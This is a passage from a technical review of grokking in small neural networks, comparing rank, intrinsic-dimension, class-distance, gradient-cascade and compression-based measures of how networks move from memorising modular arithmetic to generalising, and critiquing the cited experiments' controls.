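The lag can be much longer than 900 steps. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) reports that the effective rank of the embedding matrix, which stores a vector for each number, fell about 20,000 steps after grokking. On tasks other than arithmetic, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) found that the gap between the two largest singular values of the query matrix was still small when the network grokked and kept growing long afterwards. The gap stayed small in control runs, but those runs had no weight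 decay, so we can't tell from them whether the growth depends on generalisation.

### A fall that depends on the optimiser

Mehendale and Chopra also trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks without attention, with squared error on 35% of the table. The MLPs had 128 hidden units that square their inputs. In these networks, the effective rank of the first layer didn't fall during grokking. It was 114.6 at the start, about 116 at the onset near step 12,600, and 104 at step 100,000. On average, the fall began more than 6,000 steps after the onset. Stable rank peaked around the onset and then declined.

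Between steps 20,000 and 100,000, the largest singular value roughly doubled while the 63 smallest stayed about the same, as in the example where 4 grows to 8.

They traced the growth to the optimiser, AdamW. It divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant $\epsilon$, which prevents division by zero. Late in training the gradients were so small that $\epsilon$ dominated the sum, and AdamW behaved like gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000. When they continued three runs from step 20,000 with different values of $\epsilon$, the final effective rank ranged from about 95 to 118, and test accuracy stayed at 100%.

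MLPs trained on random labels ended with an effective rank of 113.7, so some generalising networks had a higher effective rank than these memorising ones and others a lower one. Effective rank fell by 10% in the networks that grokked but by only 1% in the random-label networks, whose final training accuracy was only 84%. Their gradients may never have become small enough for the same late growth to begin.

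Weight decay reduced the late fall in effective rank, contrary to what the early evidence suggested. The fall was 15% without weight decay and 0.5% with ten times the usual amount, because weight decay limited the growth of the strongest directions. All these networks grokked at nearly the same time.

### Counting the directions a network needs

Effective rank describes a matrix in isolation. To find out how many directions the network needs, one can delete some and see what changes. Mehendale and Chopra keep the $k$ strongest singular directions of one matrix, delete the others and leave the rest of the network unchanged. They use two counts.

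- The accuracy count is the smallest $k$ that preserves 99% of the network's test accuracy.
- The output count is the smallest $k$ for which the outputs on the test inputs change by at most 10%. In symbols, $\lVert f_{[k]}-f\rVert\leq 0.1\,\lVert f\rVert$, where $f$ lists all the outputs and $f_{[k]}$ lists those of the truncated network. For networks trained with cross-entropy, they first subtract the average score from each input's scores, because the loss ignores it.

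The accuracy count has a serious flaw because it can fall when the margin grows, even if each direction contributes exactly as much to the scores as before. The margin is the lead of the correct answer's score over the best wrong one, and a deletion makes a correct prediction wrong only if it removes this whole lead. Suppose that deleting a direction reduces the margin by 0.2. If the margin is 0.1, the answer becomes wrong and the direction counts as necessary. If the margin later grows to 0.5, the same deletion leaves the answer correct and the direction no longer counts.

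This is what happened in the MLP trained with squared error:

| Step | Median margin | Accuracy count (of 128) |
|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 0.105 | 110 |
| 20,000 | 0.470 | 65 |
| 100,000 | 0.611 | 89 |

The output count does not show the halving in dimension after generalisation, or the later expansion, that the accuracy count suggests. It was 122 just before the onset, 122 at step 20,000 and 127 at the end, compared with 116 for an untrained network and 123 for networks trained on random labels. The directions outside the accuracy count also affected accuracy. Moderate random noise in them lowered accuracy to 71%, while the same amount of noise in the directions inside the count lowered it only to 92%.

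The high output count is partly due to the loss. Squared error is minimised when the network outputs 1 for the correct remainder and 0 for the other 96. Reproducing this pattern requires waves of all 48 frequencies in equal amounts, and leaving out one changes the outputs by $\sqrt{2/97}$, or 14%. This exceeds the 10% tolerance, so a network that matches its targets must use every frequency and can therefore compute a fully general rule without being compact.

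In the transformers, the task and the number of directions both look much more like the standard account of grokking. Three thousand steps before the onset, when average test accuracy was 16%, the four main weight matrices had output counts between 27 and 53. By the end of training, they were between 8 and 13. A few frequencies are enough because cross-entropy requires only that the correct answer score well above the others. About four frequencies carried 90% of the embedding's Fourier power, and each needs a cosine and a sine, which gives roughly eight directions. The accuracy counts were nearly the same, so margins don't explain the fall.

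For three of the four matrices, the output count had completed half its fall 740 to 960 steps before the onset, about when Nanda and colleagues' excluded loss had completed half its rise. The narrowing therefore happened during the cleanup phase. In the runs that never grokked, the output counts also drifted down but ended two to nine times higher than in successful runs.

Mehendale and Chopra attribute the difference between transformer and MLP mainly to architecture. MLPs trained with cross-entropy reached output counts of 70 to 81, but only long after the onset, and stronger weight decay did not make them narrow during the onset. However, the transformer and MLP were trained with different settings, which can make the comparison misleading. In Manir and Rupa's study, an apparent twofold difference in grokking delay between transformers and MLPs shrank to a factor of 1.11 once they tuned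 the settings of both.

### Forcing the rank down

If low rank causes generalisation, imposing it from the start should make networks grok sooner. Mehendale and Chopra capped the rank of a matrix at $r$ by writing it as a product $W=AB$, where $A$ has $r$ columns and $B$ has $r$ rows.

Replacing $W$ with the product of two matrices, $A$ and $B$, also changes training, even when $r$ is too large to limit the rank. A step in $A$ and $B$ changes their product differently from a step in $W$, which can speed up learning. Weight decay on $A$ and $B$ also tends to lower the nuclear norm of the product, as described earlier. So the right comparison is a factorised control with $r=128$, which has the same two matrices but no cap on rank.

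In the MLP experiments, the apparent effect of the rank cap depends on the baseline. The unfactorised network reached its onset at about step 12,500, the factorised control at step 1,670 and the network with a cap of 32 at step 4,130. The cap therefore seems to make grokking three times faster than in the unfactorised network, but it makes grokking 2.5 times slower than in the control. The control's effective rank rose before generalisation, from 77 near step 330 to 106 at the onset, and fell only afterwards.

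For the transformer, they ran five networks at each setting and averaged the onset over those that grokked:

| Inner dimension $r$ | $W_{\text{in}}$: grokked | $W_{\text{in}}$: mean onset | Embedding: grokked | Embedding: mean onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 0 of 5 | – |
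| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | – |

The finished network needs only about 13 directions of $W_{\text{in}}$ and 8 of the embedding, so the solution fits within a rank cap of 16 or more, but these caps still didn't help. The early mean onsets in some rows are misleading because they exclude the runs that failed. With a cap of 8 on $W_{\text{in}}$, for instance, the mean of 12,500 comes from a single network.

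One possible explanation is that a network needs more directions to learn the rule than to store it. An embedding of rank 16 has room for only eight complete frequencies, so fewer are available during training. This would not explain why capping the embedding's rank at 24 worked better than capping it at 32, but that difference may be chance, given the small samples.

They also penalised the nuclear norm of the MLP's first layer from the first step. The penalty lowered effective rank from 116 to 79 at step 11,500 and delayed the onset from about step 12,700 to 16,200. A penalty three times as strong prevented learning. This is weaker evidence than the transformer caps provide, because the MLP's solution uses most of its directions and any pressure towards low rank interferes with that solution.

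Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking and not its cause. Their experiments count against the simple claim that compression causes grokking, but they can't exclude a moderate effect, because onsets vary so much that the difference in onset between the control and a cap of 32 on $W_{\text{in}}$ has a standard error of about 3,000 steps. The caps also applied from the start of training. Imposing them only after memorisation would test whether compression helps a network that has already begun to form the rule.

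Other studies report different benefits from low-rank penalties. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) compared such a penalty with ordinary weight decay on handwritten digits with partly random labels. With 60% of the labels replaced, accuracy was 17.8 percentage points higher with the low-rank penalty, and the networks memorised fewer of the wrong labels. This is compatible with the results from the caps, because a penalty can keep a network from storing errors without helping it find a rule sooner. In *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026), an explicit penalty strengthened the tendency towards low rank, particularly when training data were scarce. That study lacks results from repeated runs with confidence intervals and, as stated in its discussion, does not establish a causal link between falling rank and generalisation. Other ways to intervene include penalising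 spectral entropy, which is the logarithm of effective rank, and directly controlling the geometry of the activations.

### The Fourier participation ratio

Because rank falls so late, a measure of the weights that changes earlier would be useful. The Fourier inverse participation ratio is a natural candidate for modular addition. The calculation takes the Fourier transform of each hidden unit's weights on the $p$ possible values of $a$ and scales the amplitudes so that their squares add up to 1. The ratio is the sum of the fourth powers of these amplitudes, averaged over units. A single wave appears as two equal components in the transform, each with squared amplitude 1/2, so it scores $\tfrac14+\tfrac14=\tfrac12$. Unstructured weights score about 0.02 to 0.03.

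Doshi and colleagues used this ratio in 2024 to distinguish generalising units from memorising ones. Mehendale and Chopra later tested whether it could be used to predict grokking. They recorded its average over an initial window of training and raised an alarm when the ratio later exceeded that average by three standard deviations.

The alarm went off before the onset in all 15 MLPs that grokked, but it also went off in all 12 negative controls, because the ratio rises in those too. In the MLPs, the length of the warning was an artefact of the window length, because the ratio rose so steadily that the alarm nearly always went off as soon as the window ended. A window of 2,500 steps gave a median warning of 10,000 steps, and a window of 10,000 steps gave one of 2,500.

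They tried 63 combinations of measure, window and threshold on the MLPs. Only one, based on gradient size, detected every onset early without false alarms. With a shorter window, the same measure raised false alarms in all five controls. They treat the result as exploratory because one success in 63 attempts could easily be luck. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* cites a different Fourier measure, by Sivasankar, that reaches its final level about 1,700 steps before grokking on average. That measure would also need to be tested for false alarms on networks that never grok.

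### How the rank measures perform on the four tests

| Measure | Separates memorising from generalising networks | When it changes | Negative controls | Needs only training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | Yes in transformers, not reliably in MLPs | Mostly after the onset | Falls less | Yes |
| Stable rank | Little evidence | From about the onset in MLPs | Little evidence | Yes |
| Accuracy count | Not meaningful for memorising networks | After the onset in MLPs | Not applicable | No |
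| Output count | Yes in transformers, not in MLPs trained with squared error | During cleanup in transformers | Falls less in transformers | Yes, if computed on training inputs |
| Fourier participation ratio | Unclear | Before the onset | Rises in all of them | Yes, but assumes waves |
| Active hidden units | Yes within a run on sparse parity | With the fall in test loss | Not tested | Yes |

The accuracy count performs worst because it depends on test accuracy, and a memorising network has hardly any to preserve. The count is therefore not useful for the networks one wants to compare. Merrill and colleagues' count of active units can use training inputs alone, but it also depends only on whether predictions change, so growing margins could lower it too.

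The output count is the most convincing of these measures in transformers, but it depends on the tolerance chosen. With squared error, raising the tolerance from 10% to 15% would allow a network to drop one frequency. Anyone using the count should therefore report it at several tolerances, along with the count for a memorising network with the same architecture and loss.

None of the comparisons matches training loss exactly. This matters less than it did for the LLC, because multiplying all the outputs by a constant makes a classifier more confident but leaves the output count unchanged. Effective rank is also unchanged if the extra confidence comes from scaling up a whole weight matrix, but it changes if the confidence comes from strengthening only the leading directions. A fair comparison of effective rank therefore still requires checkpoints with similar training loss.

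## Dimension of internal representations and of gradient dynamics

The rank of a weight matrix accounts for every input a layer could receive, but in practice the layer receives only some of them. Another approach is to run the network on real examples and record the activations. Each example gives one vector per layer, so a dataset gives a cloud of points for each layer, and one can measure how many dimensions the cloud has.

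### Curved and flat dimensions

The intrinsic dimension of a cloud of points is the number of coordinates needed to describe it locally. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a single angle locates each point on it. A linear measure, however, gives 2, because a circle lies in a plane but not on a straight line.

A common linear measure is the participation ratio. One computes the covariance matrix of the activations, whose eigenvalues $\mu_i$ are the variances along perpendicular directions, and takes

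$$D_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\mu_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\mu_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio is $k$ when $k$ of the variances are equal and the rest are zero. For example, points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 have a variance of 1/2 in each of two directions, so their participation ratio is $1^2/(\tfrac14+\tfrac14)=2$.

The two measures can differ much more in a network that has learned modular addition. A network that uses five frequencies places each number on five circles at once, which takes ten linear directions. If the circles are equally large, the participation ratio is 10. The intrinsic dimension is in principle 1, because the points lie on a single closed curve. Learning another frequency would raise the participation ratio by 2 and leave the intrinsic dimension unchanged.

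### Estimating intrinsic dimension from two neighbours

*Less is More* (2025) measures intrinsic dimension with the two-nearest-neighbour estimator (TwoNN), which Facco and colleagues published in 2017. In its simplest form it has three steps:

1. For each of the $N$ points, measure the distance $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and the distance $r_2$ to its second nearest.
2. Take the logarithm of the ratio $r_2/r_1$.
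3. Divide the number of points by the sum of these logarithms:

$$\hat d=\frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log(r_{2,i}/r_{1,i})}.$$

If the points are scattered evenly in $d$ dimensions, then for a given $r_2$ the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. A ball of radius $r_2/m$ fills a share $m^{-d}$ of that volume, so the ratio $r_2/r_1$ exceeds $m$ with probability $m^{-d}$. The median ratio is 2 in one dimension, 1.41 in two and 1.07 in ten. The average logarithm of the ratio is $1/d$, which gives the formula. *Less is More* instead estimates $d$ by fitting a line to the distribution of the ratios.

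For example, if five points have ratios 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8 and 3.0, the logarithms add up to 2.45 and the estimate is $5/2.45\approx2.0$. Changing the last ratio from 3.0 to 1.5 would raise the estimate to 2.8, so one needs far more than five points. *Less is More* applies the estimator separately to the neighbourhood of each point (its 64 nearest neighbours in the grokking experiments) and averages the results.

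The estimator assumes the points are scattered at random, with constant density out to the second neighbour. A perfect version of the circular rule violates this assumption. If the network spaces the numbers evenly around its circles, $a+\delta$ and $a-\delta$ are always equally far from $a$. Every ratio is then 1, every logarithm is 0 and the estimate is infinite. Real activations are less regular, but learning the rule doesn't automatically lower the estimate.

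In *Less is More*, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each coordinate of a language model's activations changed the estimated dimension by more than 1. The estimate also depends on the sample and neighbourhood sizes, so only changes within one setup are meaningful.

### Addition modulo 197

*Less is More* reports a grokking experiment with small two-layer transformers trained on seven fractions of the addition table modulo 197, from 10% to 50%. Each fraction had five runs, all with the same weight decay. The dimension estimates used up to 3,000 last-layer vectors from the training examples and did not need the labels.

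Training accuracy was almost perfect early in every run. The networks trained on 10% and 15% of the table did not generalise within 60,000 steps. Their test accuracy never rose above the training fraction, which is about what a lookup table that ignores the order of $a$ and $b$ would score.

In all runs, the mean local dimension rose over the first few thousand steps. In the runs that grokked, it then dropped substantially, starting at about the time test accuracy began to rise. That time varied a lot between runs, and the timing of the drop varied with it. At 10% and 15%, the dimension rose and then stayed mostly flat.

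This evidence is stronger than that for most of the rank measures. The failed runs had the same weight decay and training length as the successful ones, so weight decay alone cannot explain the drop. The number of sampled vectors cannot explain it either, since even 10% of the table contains about 3,900 pairs. But the failed runs also had fewer examples to store, so a network that memorised random labels on 50% of the table would be a stronger control.

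*Less is More* describes the drop as predicting grokking, but the drop coincides with the first rise in test accuracy. Its advantage is that one can see it without test data.

The meaning of the drop is less clear. The vectors come from every position in the sequence, including the operands and the operation symbol, but the network produces its answer at the equals sign. Once the network has learned the rule, a vector's nearest neighbours may also be vectors for other operand pairs with the same answer. The estimate would then describe how those pairs differ rather than the circle that the answers form.

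### Pushing the dimension down

If a falling dimension helps a network to generalise, forcing the dimension down should make the network generalise sooner. Kazanskii (2026) tested this in *How to Tame Grokking* with a penalty on the activations. The penalty is the sum of all covariance eigenvalues except the $d^*$ largest, so it discourages variance outside the $d^*$ leading directions in each hidden layer. For MLPs, the penalty normally starts at step 2,000, to give the network time to fit its training data, and reaches full strength 333 steps later.

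The effect on MLPs was large. For networks with 128 hidden units trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 97, the mean time to grok fell from 362,100 steps to 6,900. This 52-fold speed-up counts one baseline run that never grokked as taking 500,000 steps. Kazanskii's separate timing analysis leaves out that run and gives a baseline mean of 283,400 steps, which would make the speed-up about 41-fold.

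Kazanskii also reports that in networks without the penalty, the participation ratio stays high for most of training and collapses sharply near the grokking transition. The timing analysis puts the collapse much earlier. It defines collapse as the first step at which the deepest layer's participation ratio is below half its value at initialisation. This happened at step 19,100 on average, when 93% of the wait for grokking remained. Both descriptions can be right only if the dimension falls early, recovers and falls again. The early collapse is not much use for predicting when the network will generalise. The penalised runs don't help establish the order of events, because the penalty itself pushes the dimension down.

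Kazanskii concludes that changing the geometry of the activations is enough to change when grokking happens, but does not claim that dimension is the only cause. This seems to conflict with Mehendale and Chopra's finding that rank caps did not speed up grokking relative to a factorised control. However, the caps were absolute limits on the weights from the first step, whereas Kazanskii's penalty is a soft pressure on the activations that starts later.

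For transformers, the two studies largely agree. At width 32, a penalty that pushed towards four dimensions ($d^*=4$) roughly halved the time to grok. At width 64, all five networks grokked without the penalty, but only two of five did with it within the 200,000 steps allowed. At width 128, only one of five grokked with the penalty within that limit. Kazanskii suggests that the target may need retuning as the width increases.

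It is uncertain whether the lower dimension itself helps the MLPs. A target of 64 dimensions worked as well as a target of 16, with a mean of about 7,000 steps for both. The penalty also depends on the overall size of the activations. Halving every activation removes three quarters of the penalty but leaves the participation ratio unchanged. A useful control would penalise the total variance without favouring low dimension.

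The results for weight decay suggest that this control matters. Without the penalty, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the mean time to grok to 27,200 steps, although the times varied widely. The best of the five values Kazanskii tried, 1.0, was also the highest, so a higher value might have worked even better.

The penalty's starting time may explain less of the disagreement than it seems to. On addition, grokking was fastest when the penalty started between steps 2,000 and 4,000, which Kazanskii interprets as a critical window. On modular division, the means at several starting times each include one failed run counted as 500,000 steps. Without those failures, every start between steps 500 and 8,000 gives a mean of 13,000 to 18,000 steps, with no clear window.

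### Distances between classes

A network that generalises should give similar vectors to unseen inputs with the same answer. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, measures this directly with the inter/intra-class distance ratio. The measure is not a dimension, but it is meant to detect the same reorganisation of the activations. Let $\phi(x)$ be the vector just before the output layer, and let $m_c$ be the average vector for inputs whose correct answer is $c$. Then

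$$\text{ILDR}=\frac{\text{average of }\lVert m_c-m_{c'}\rVert^2\text{ over pairs of answers}}{\text{average of }\lVert\phi(x)-m_c\rVert^2\text{ within each answer}}.$$

If the class centres are 10 apart and every vector is 1 away from its own centre, the ratio is 100. Golwala records the ratio at step 3,000 and raises an alarm when it reaches 2.5 times that value. In eight transformers trained on multiplication modulo 97, the mean onset was step 5,100, and the alarm came an average of 950 steps earlier, with a standard deviation of 250. An alarm based on the size of the weights came 450 steps after the onset.

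Golwala computes the ratio on labelled examples that the network has not trained on. Memorised training examples therefore cannot inflate it, but it doesn't meet the requirement of using only training data. The lead is measured to the point where accuracy reaches 95%, so it doesn't show how much warning the ratio adds beyond a visible rise in test accuracy. In five other runs, accuracy 200 steps after the alarm ranged from 7% to 99%.

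The lead disappeared in single runs with more training data. With 40% of the table, the alarm came 500 steps after the onset, and with 50% the two coincided. Golwala attributes this to reorganisation and generalisation happening almost together when data is plentiful. A simpler explanation is that the baseline comes from step 3,000 and these networks grokked at steps 3,000 and 3,100, which left no time for an early alarm.

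All the networks that Golwala trained without intervention grokked, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. This gap is serious because the Fourier participation ratio, which also rises before the onset, gave false alarms in every negative control.

Golwala also changed the training settings when the alarm went off. Tripling weight decay moved the mean onset from step 5,567 to 5,000, and cutting it to a tenth delayed the onset to 16,267. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept two of three networks from grokking within 20,000 steps. These two networks can't serve as negative controls, because the change came after the alarm. The results mainly show that weight decay and the learning rate affect grokking. Golwala takes them as a sign that the ratio tracks a condition for generalisation, but the experiment didn't include the same changes at other times.

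### Encoder and readout

The vectors fed into the output layer can improve before the network's answers do. *Two Speeds of Learning* studies this by dividing the network into an encoder, which produces those vectors, and a readout, the final linear layer that turns them into scores.

The main measure of the encoder is its critical dimension. One projects the encoder's vectors onto a random subspace and checks whether flat boundaries can still separate vectors with different answers. The critical dimension is the smallest subspace dimension at which this succeeds at least half the time. A low value means the classes are easy to separate, so it measures how well the vectors are organised for the task rather than how many directions they occupy.

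The experiments covered modular addition, permutation composition and sparse parity. The critical dimension fell gradually throughout training. Depending on the task and architecture, roughly 20–80% of the total fall on training data, and 5–50% of the fall on test data, came before the onset. This conflicts with a strict reading of a well-known account of grokking, in which a network first fits its readout to nearly fixed features and learns better features only later. On that reading, the critical dimension would stay level until the onset and then drop.

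This agrees with Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's finding that a new output layer could generalise thousands of steps before the network's own did. At the low end of the range, however, 95% of the fall on test data came after the onset, so the fall wasn't equally gradual in every case. A gradual fall makes the critical dimension a poor indicator of the transition, because part of the fall happens while the network is still memorising.

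*Two Speeds of Learning* also measured how closely the similarity between two examples' vectors matched whether they had the same answer. Before the onset, the match was much better for training examples than for test examples, so updates to the readout favoured the training set. The difference faded as the networks generalised.

The same tools give a different result for the delayed generalisation that Liu and colleagues reported in 2022 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They produced the delay by multiplying the initial weights by more than four and training on only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. During the plateau, the critical dimension rose and a newly fitted readout became less accurate, so the encoder was getting worse while the network's own readout overfitted the training images. The delay disappeared with ordinary initial weights and more data.

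*Two Speeds of Learning* therefore calls this case a readout artefact. Its evidence is that the network ended at about 80% test accuracy, whereas a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, easily reaches almost 98%. The 98% figure is typical of training on all 60,000 images, so the smaller training set may explain part of the gap. The network still fits the usual definition of grokking, but a measure that changes during this kind of grokking hasn't necessarily detected a move from a lookup table to a rule.

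### Cascades in the gradient

Some researchers use "effective dimension" for properties of the training process instead of the trained network. Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, borrows a model of earthquakes to study how the gradient's entries relate to one another:

1. Take the gradient, which has one entry for each of the network's $N$ parameters, and link the parameters in a random graph that has nothing to do with the network's layers.
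2. Set a threshold that 10% of the entries exceed in absolute value.
3. Let every entry above the threshold pass 30% of its value to its neighbours in the graph. This may push some of them over the threshold too.
4. Repeat for up to 20 rounds and count all the transfers. The total is the size of the cascade.
5. Do this for networks of several sizes and fit the largest cascade to $s_{\max}\propto N^{D}$.

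The exponent $D$ describes how the largest cascade grows with the number of parameters, $N$. Doubling $N$ doubles the largest cascade if $D=1$ and multiplies it by 2.3 if $D=1.2$. The procedure biases $D$ towards 1, because a tenth of the parameters always start above the threshold, so every cascade has at least $N/10$ transfers. Random gradients with independent entries gave an exponent of 0.99.

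Two weeks later, Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, applied the method to transformers trained on addition modulo 59. The exponents changed in opposite directions:

| Task | Data split | Parameters | $D$ before the transition | $D$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | None | 81–2,001 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Addition modulo 59 | 80% training, 20% test | 6,635–115,003 | 1.12 | 0.92 |

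XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. It has only four possible input pairs, and Wang used all four for both training and evaluation, so the experiment can't distinguish memorisation from generalisation. The transition is when the network learns the four answers. Wang acknowledges that this is not delayed generalisation in the usual sense but considers it an advantage because it isolates the change in the gradients.

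The XOR paper calls the modular addition result an "identical" signature, although the exponent falls there instead of rising. In the later paper, Wang treats the crossing of $D=1$ as the signature and its direction as dependent on the task. This makes the exponent hard to interpret, because a value of 1.15 would be typical of a trained network on XOR, but on modular addition it would be typical of a network that had not yet generalised.

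The later paper does have negative controls. $D$ stayed above 1 for transformers that failed to grok, and Wang reports that it diverged from the values for successful runs 100 to 200 epochs before the onset. But the successful group contained six chosen widths, while the failed group contained every available width. Since $D$ is a slope fitted across network sizes, the choice of sizes could explain some of the difference.

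The crossing is also hard to use as a forecast, because it appears only when one aligns each successful run to its own onset, which is unknown in advance. Plotting the same runs against ordinary training time doesn't reveal it.

The effect is small compared with the method's uncertainty. In the XOR paper, the redistributed gradients also updated the weights, so the measurement altered the training. The later paper checks this by computing the cascades on copies of the gradients, and finds that the exponent changes by at most 0.14. Wang considers the exponent stable, but the reported values of 1.12 and 0.92 differ from 1 by only 0.12 and 0.08.

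The exponent differs more fundamentally from the other measures because calculating it requires a family of networks of different sizes. It also doesn't count the directions that any of those networks uses.

### The path through weight space

One can also count the dimensions of the path the weights follow during training. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, saved the attention matrices of two-layer transformers every 100 steps and subtracted their initial values. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which these changes vary most, called the first component. A perfectly straight path would have all its variance in that component.

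The first component held 68–83% of the variance, which Xu describes as essentially one-dimensional. Even a long random walk in a space with very many dimensions has about 61% of its variance in the first component, because the variances of successive components fall off roughly as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The excess in the training runs is moderate but real, since Xu found them 5 to 20 standard deviations above a random walk.

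Weight decay probably explains part of the excess, because it moves the initial weights towards zero along a straight line. It was as strong as in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers. Runs without weight decay also had fairly high values, so a nearly one-dimensional path is not specific to grokking.

Xu also measured the curvature of the loss by applying two gradient updates in both orders and comparing the results. On a flat or evenly sloping loss, the results are the same. At the standard learning rate, the gap between the results began to grow 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90% in the networks that grokked. The gap also grew 30- to 50-fold on two operations that the networks never learned to generalise, so its growth alone does not reliably predict generalisation.

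Nearly all of this curvature lay outside the main directions of the path. Xu found that suppressing the part of the gradient outside those directions prevented grokking, and that stronger suppression had a stronger effect. However, there were only 16 to 24 main directions in a space of about 290,000 dimensions, so complete suppression would remove almost every direction in which the network could learn.

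## Description length: compressing the network and counting its linear pieces

Rank and intrinsic dimension measure how many directions a network uses, but not how precisely its weights must be specified along them. A network that uses ten directions and needs six decimal places for each can hold more information than one that uses twenty and needs only one decimal place. Description length accounts for both in a single count of bits.

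### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, in some fixed programming language. A string of a million ones has very low complexity, because the program needs only the digit and the number of repetitions. Most strings can't be compressed much. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of $n$ bits can be compressed by more than 10 bits, because there are fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that most of the data people care about are exceptions.

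No program can compute this complexity for every string. If one could, a program of perhaps 10,000 bits could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But that string's complexity would be at most 10,000 bits, because the program prints it, which is a contradiction. Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* that ruling out a shorter program requires knowing whether it will ever stop, which no general method can decide.

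Compression gives an easy upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity. A compressed file and its decompressor together form a program that prints the original, so their combined length is at least the original's Kolmogorov complexity. A short compressed file therefore proves that the original is simple, but a long one may only mean that the compressor missed a pattern.

The minimum description length principle uses bits to choose between explanations of data. The best model $M$ of a dataset $D$ minimises

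$$C(M)+H(D\mid M),$$

where $C(M)$ is the number of bits that describe the model and $H(D\mid M)$ is the number still needed to describe the data once one has the model. For subtraction modulo 113 with 3,830 training pairs, each answer costs $\log_2 113=6.82$ bits without a model, or about 26,000 bits in total. A lookup table moves those 26,000 bits from the second term to the first and saves nothing, whereas a rule saves nearly all of them.

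### Compressing with a tolerance

Trained weights contain random leftovers from initialisation and from the noise of training, and an ordinary compressor has to store them. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, therefore discard as much detail as the loss allows before they compress. They process each checkpoint as follows:

1. Choose a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and a bin width $\Delta$.
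2. Replace each weight matrix with its strongest singular directions, keeping just enough for their singular values to make up a share $\tau$ of the total. Leave the matrix alone if this saves no numbers.
3. Round every remaining number to the nearest multiple of $\Delta$.
4. If the training loss has moved by less than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, compress the result with bzip2, a standard file compressor, and record the size.
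5. Repeat with other values of $\tau$ and $\Delta$, and keep the smallest size.

For example, a 128 × 512 matrix has 65,536 entries, and each singular direction takes 640 numbers to store. Keeping 10 directions reduces the matrix to 6,400 numbers, while keeping more than 102 saves no space. The final size bounds the complexity of a simplified network that performs almost as well as the original, but it does not bound the complexity of the original weights.

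DeMoss and colleagues trained transformers on four operations modulo 113. They used one layer and 20% of the table for addition and multiplication, and two layers and 30% for subtraction and division. Most of their curves average six random seeds. With $\varepsilon=1$, the compressed files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those bzip2 produced from the raw weights. This reduction matters because the size of the raw compressed file barely changed during training, dipping only slightly around step 1,000, when the regularised networks generalised.

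The compressed size of the regularised networks rose as they memorised the training data and fell as they generalised. The unregularised networks also memorised the data but never generalised, and their compressed size stayed high.

The rise follows partly from the definition. Setting every weight to zero gives a loss of $\log 113=4.7$, which is usually close to the loss of an untrained network, so the procedure can in principle compress an untrained network to almost nothing. Only sizes measured after memorisation help to distinguish a rule from a lookup table.

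The contrast between the two groups is also harder to interpret because DeMoss and colleagues' regulariser might shrink the file even in a network that never generalised. The procedure rounds the weights and removes weak singular directions before compressing. The regulariser combines weight decay, random noise added to the weights during training and a penalty on rank. The noise makes a network less sensitive to the rounding, and the penalty makes it less sensitive to the loss of those directions.

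Networks trained with weight decay alone are a fairer test, but they provide weaker evidence. DeMoss and colleagues also tried a simpler procedure that only rounds the weights, which produced files about twice as large. It did not detect the rise and fall on addition and subtraction in the networks with weight decay alone. They conclude that detecting the effect requires fairly tight compression.

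### Penalising spectral entropy

The rank penalty adds $\beta H$ to the loss, with $\beta=0.1$. Here $H$ is the spectral entropy, the logarithm of effective rank, and $p_i$ is again each singular value's share of the total. Differentiating shows what the penalty does to a single singular value:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial\sigma_i}=-\frac{\log p_i+H}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

This is positive when $p_i$ is less than 1 divided by the effective rank. The penalty therefore shrinks singular values whose share of the total is below that threshold and enlarges those above it. For singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the effective rank is 3.36 and the threshold is 0.30, so the largest value grows and the other three shrink. A nuclear-norm penalty would push all four down equally. Scaling down the whole matrix leaves the spectral entropy unchanged, so small weights alone don't lower the penalty.

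Of the methods compared, the full regulariser produced networks with the lowest effective rank and the shortest total description. DeMoss and colleagues say that their regulariser causes grokking, but it includes weight decay, which was enough to cause grokking on its own. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the rank penalty's contribution. Mehendale and Chopra found that penalising the nuclear norm delayed grokking in their MLPs.

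*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports that, on average over ten runs, a normalised spectral entropy fell below 0.609 before test accuracy rose. But the entropy fell steadily throughout training, so any threshold above its value when test accuracy began to rise would have given an early signal. In ten runs with an intervention, grokking began about 5,000 steps later on average, but it still occurred in all ten.

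### What a short file guarantees

Compressed size has a formal link to generalisation that the other measures lack. DeMoss and colleagues take this link from *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023). There are few short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them fits many examples by luck.

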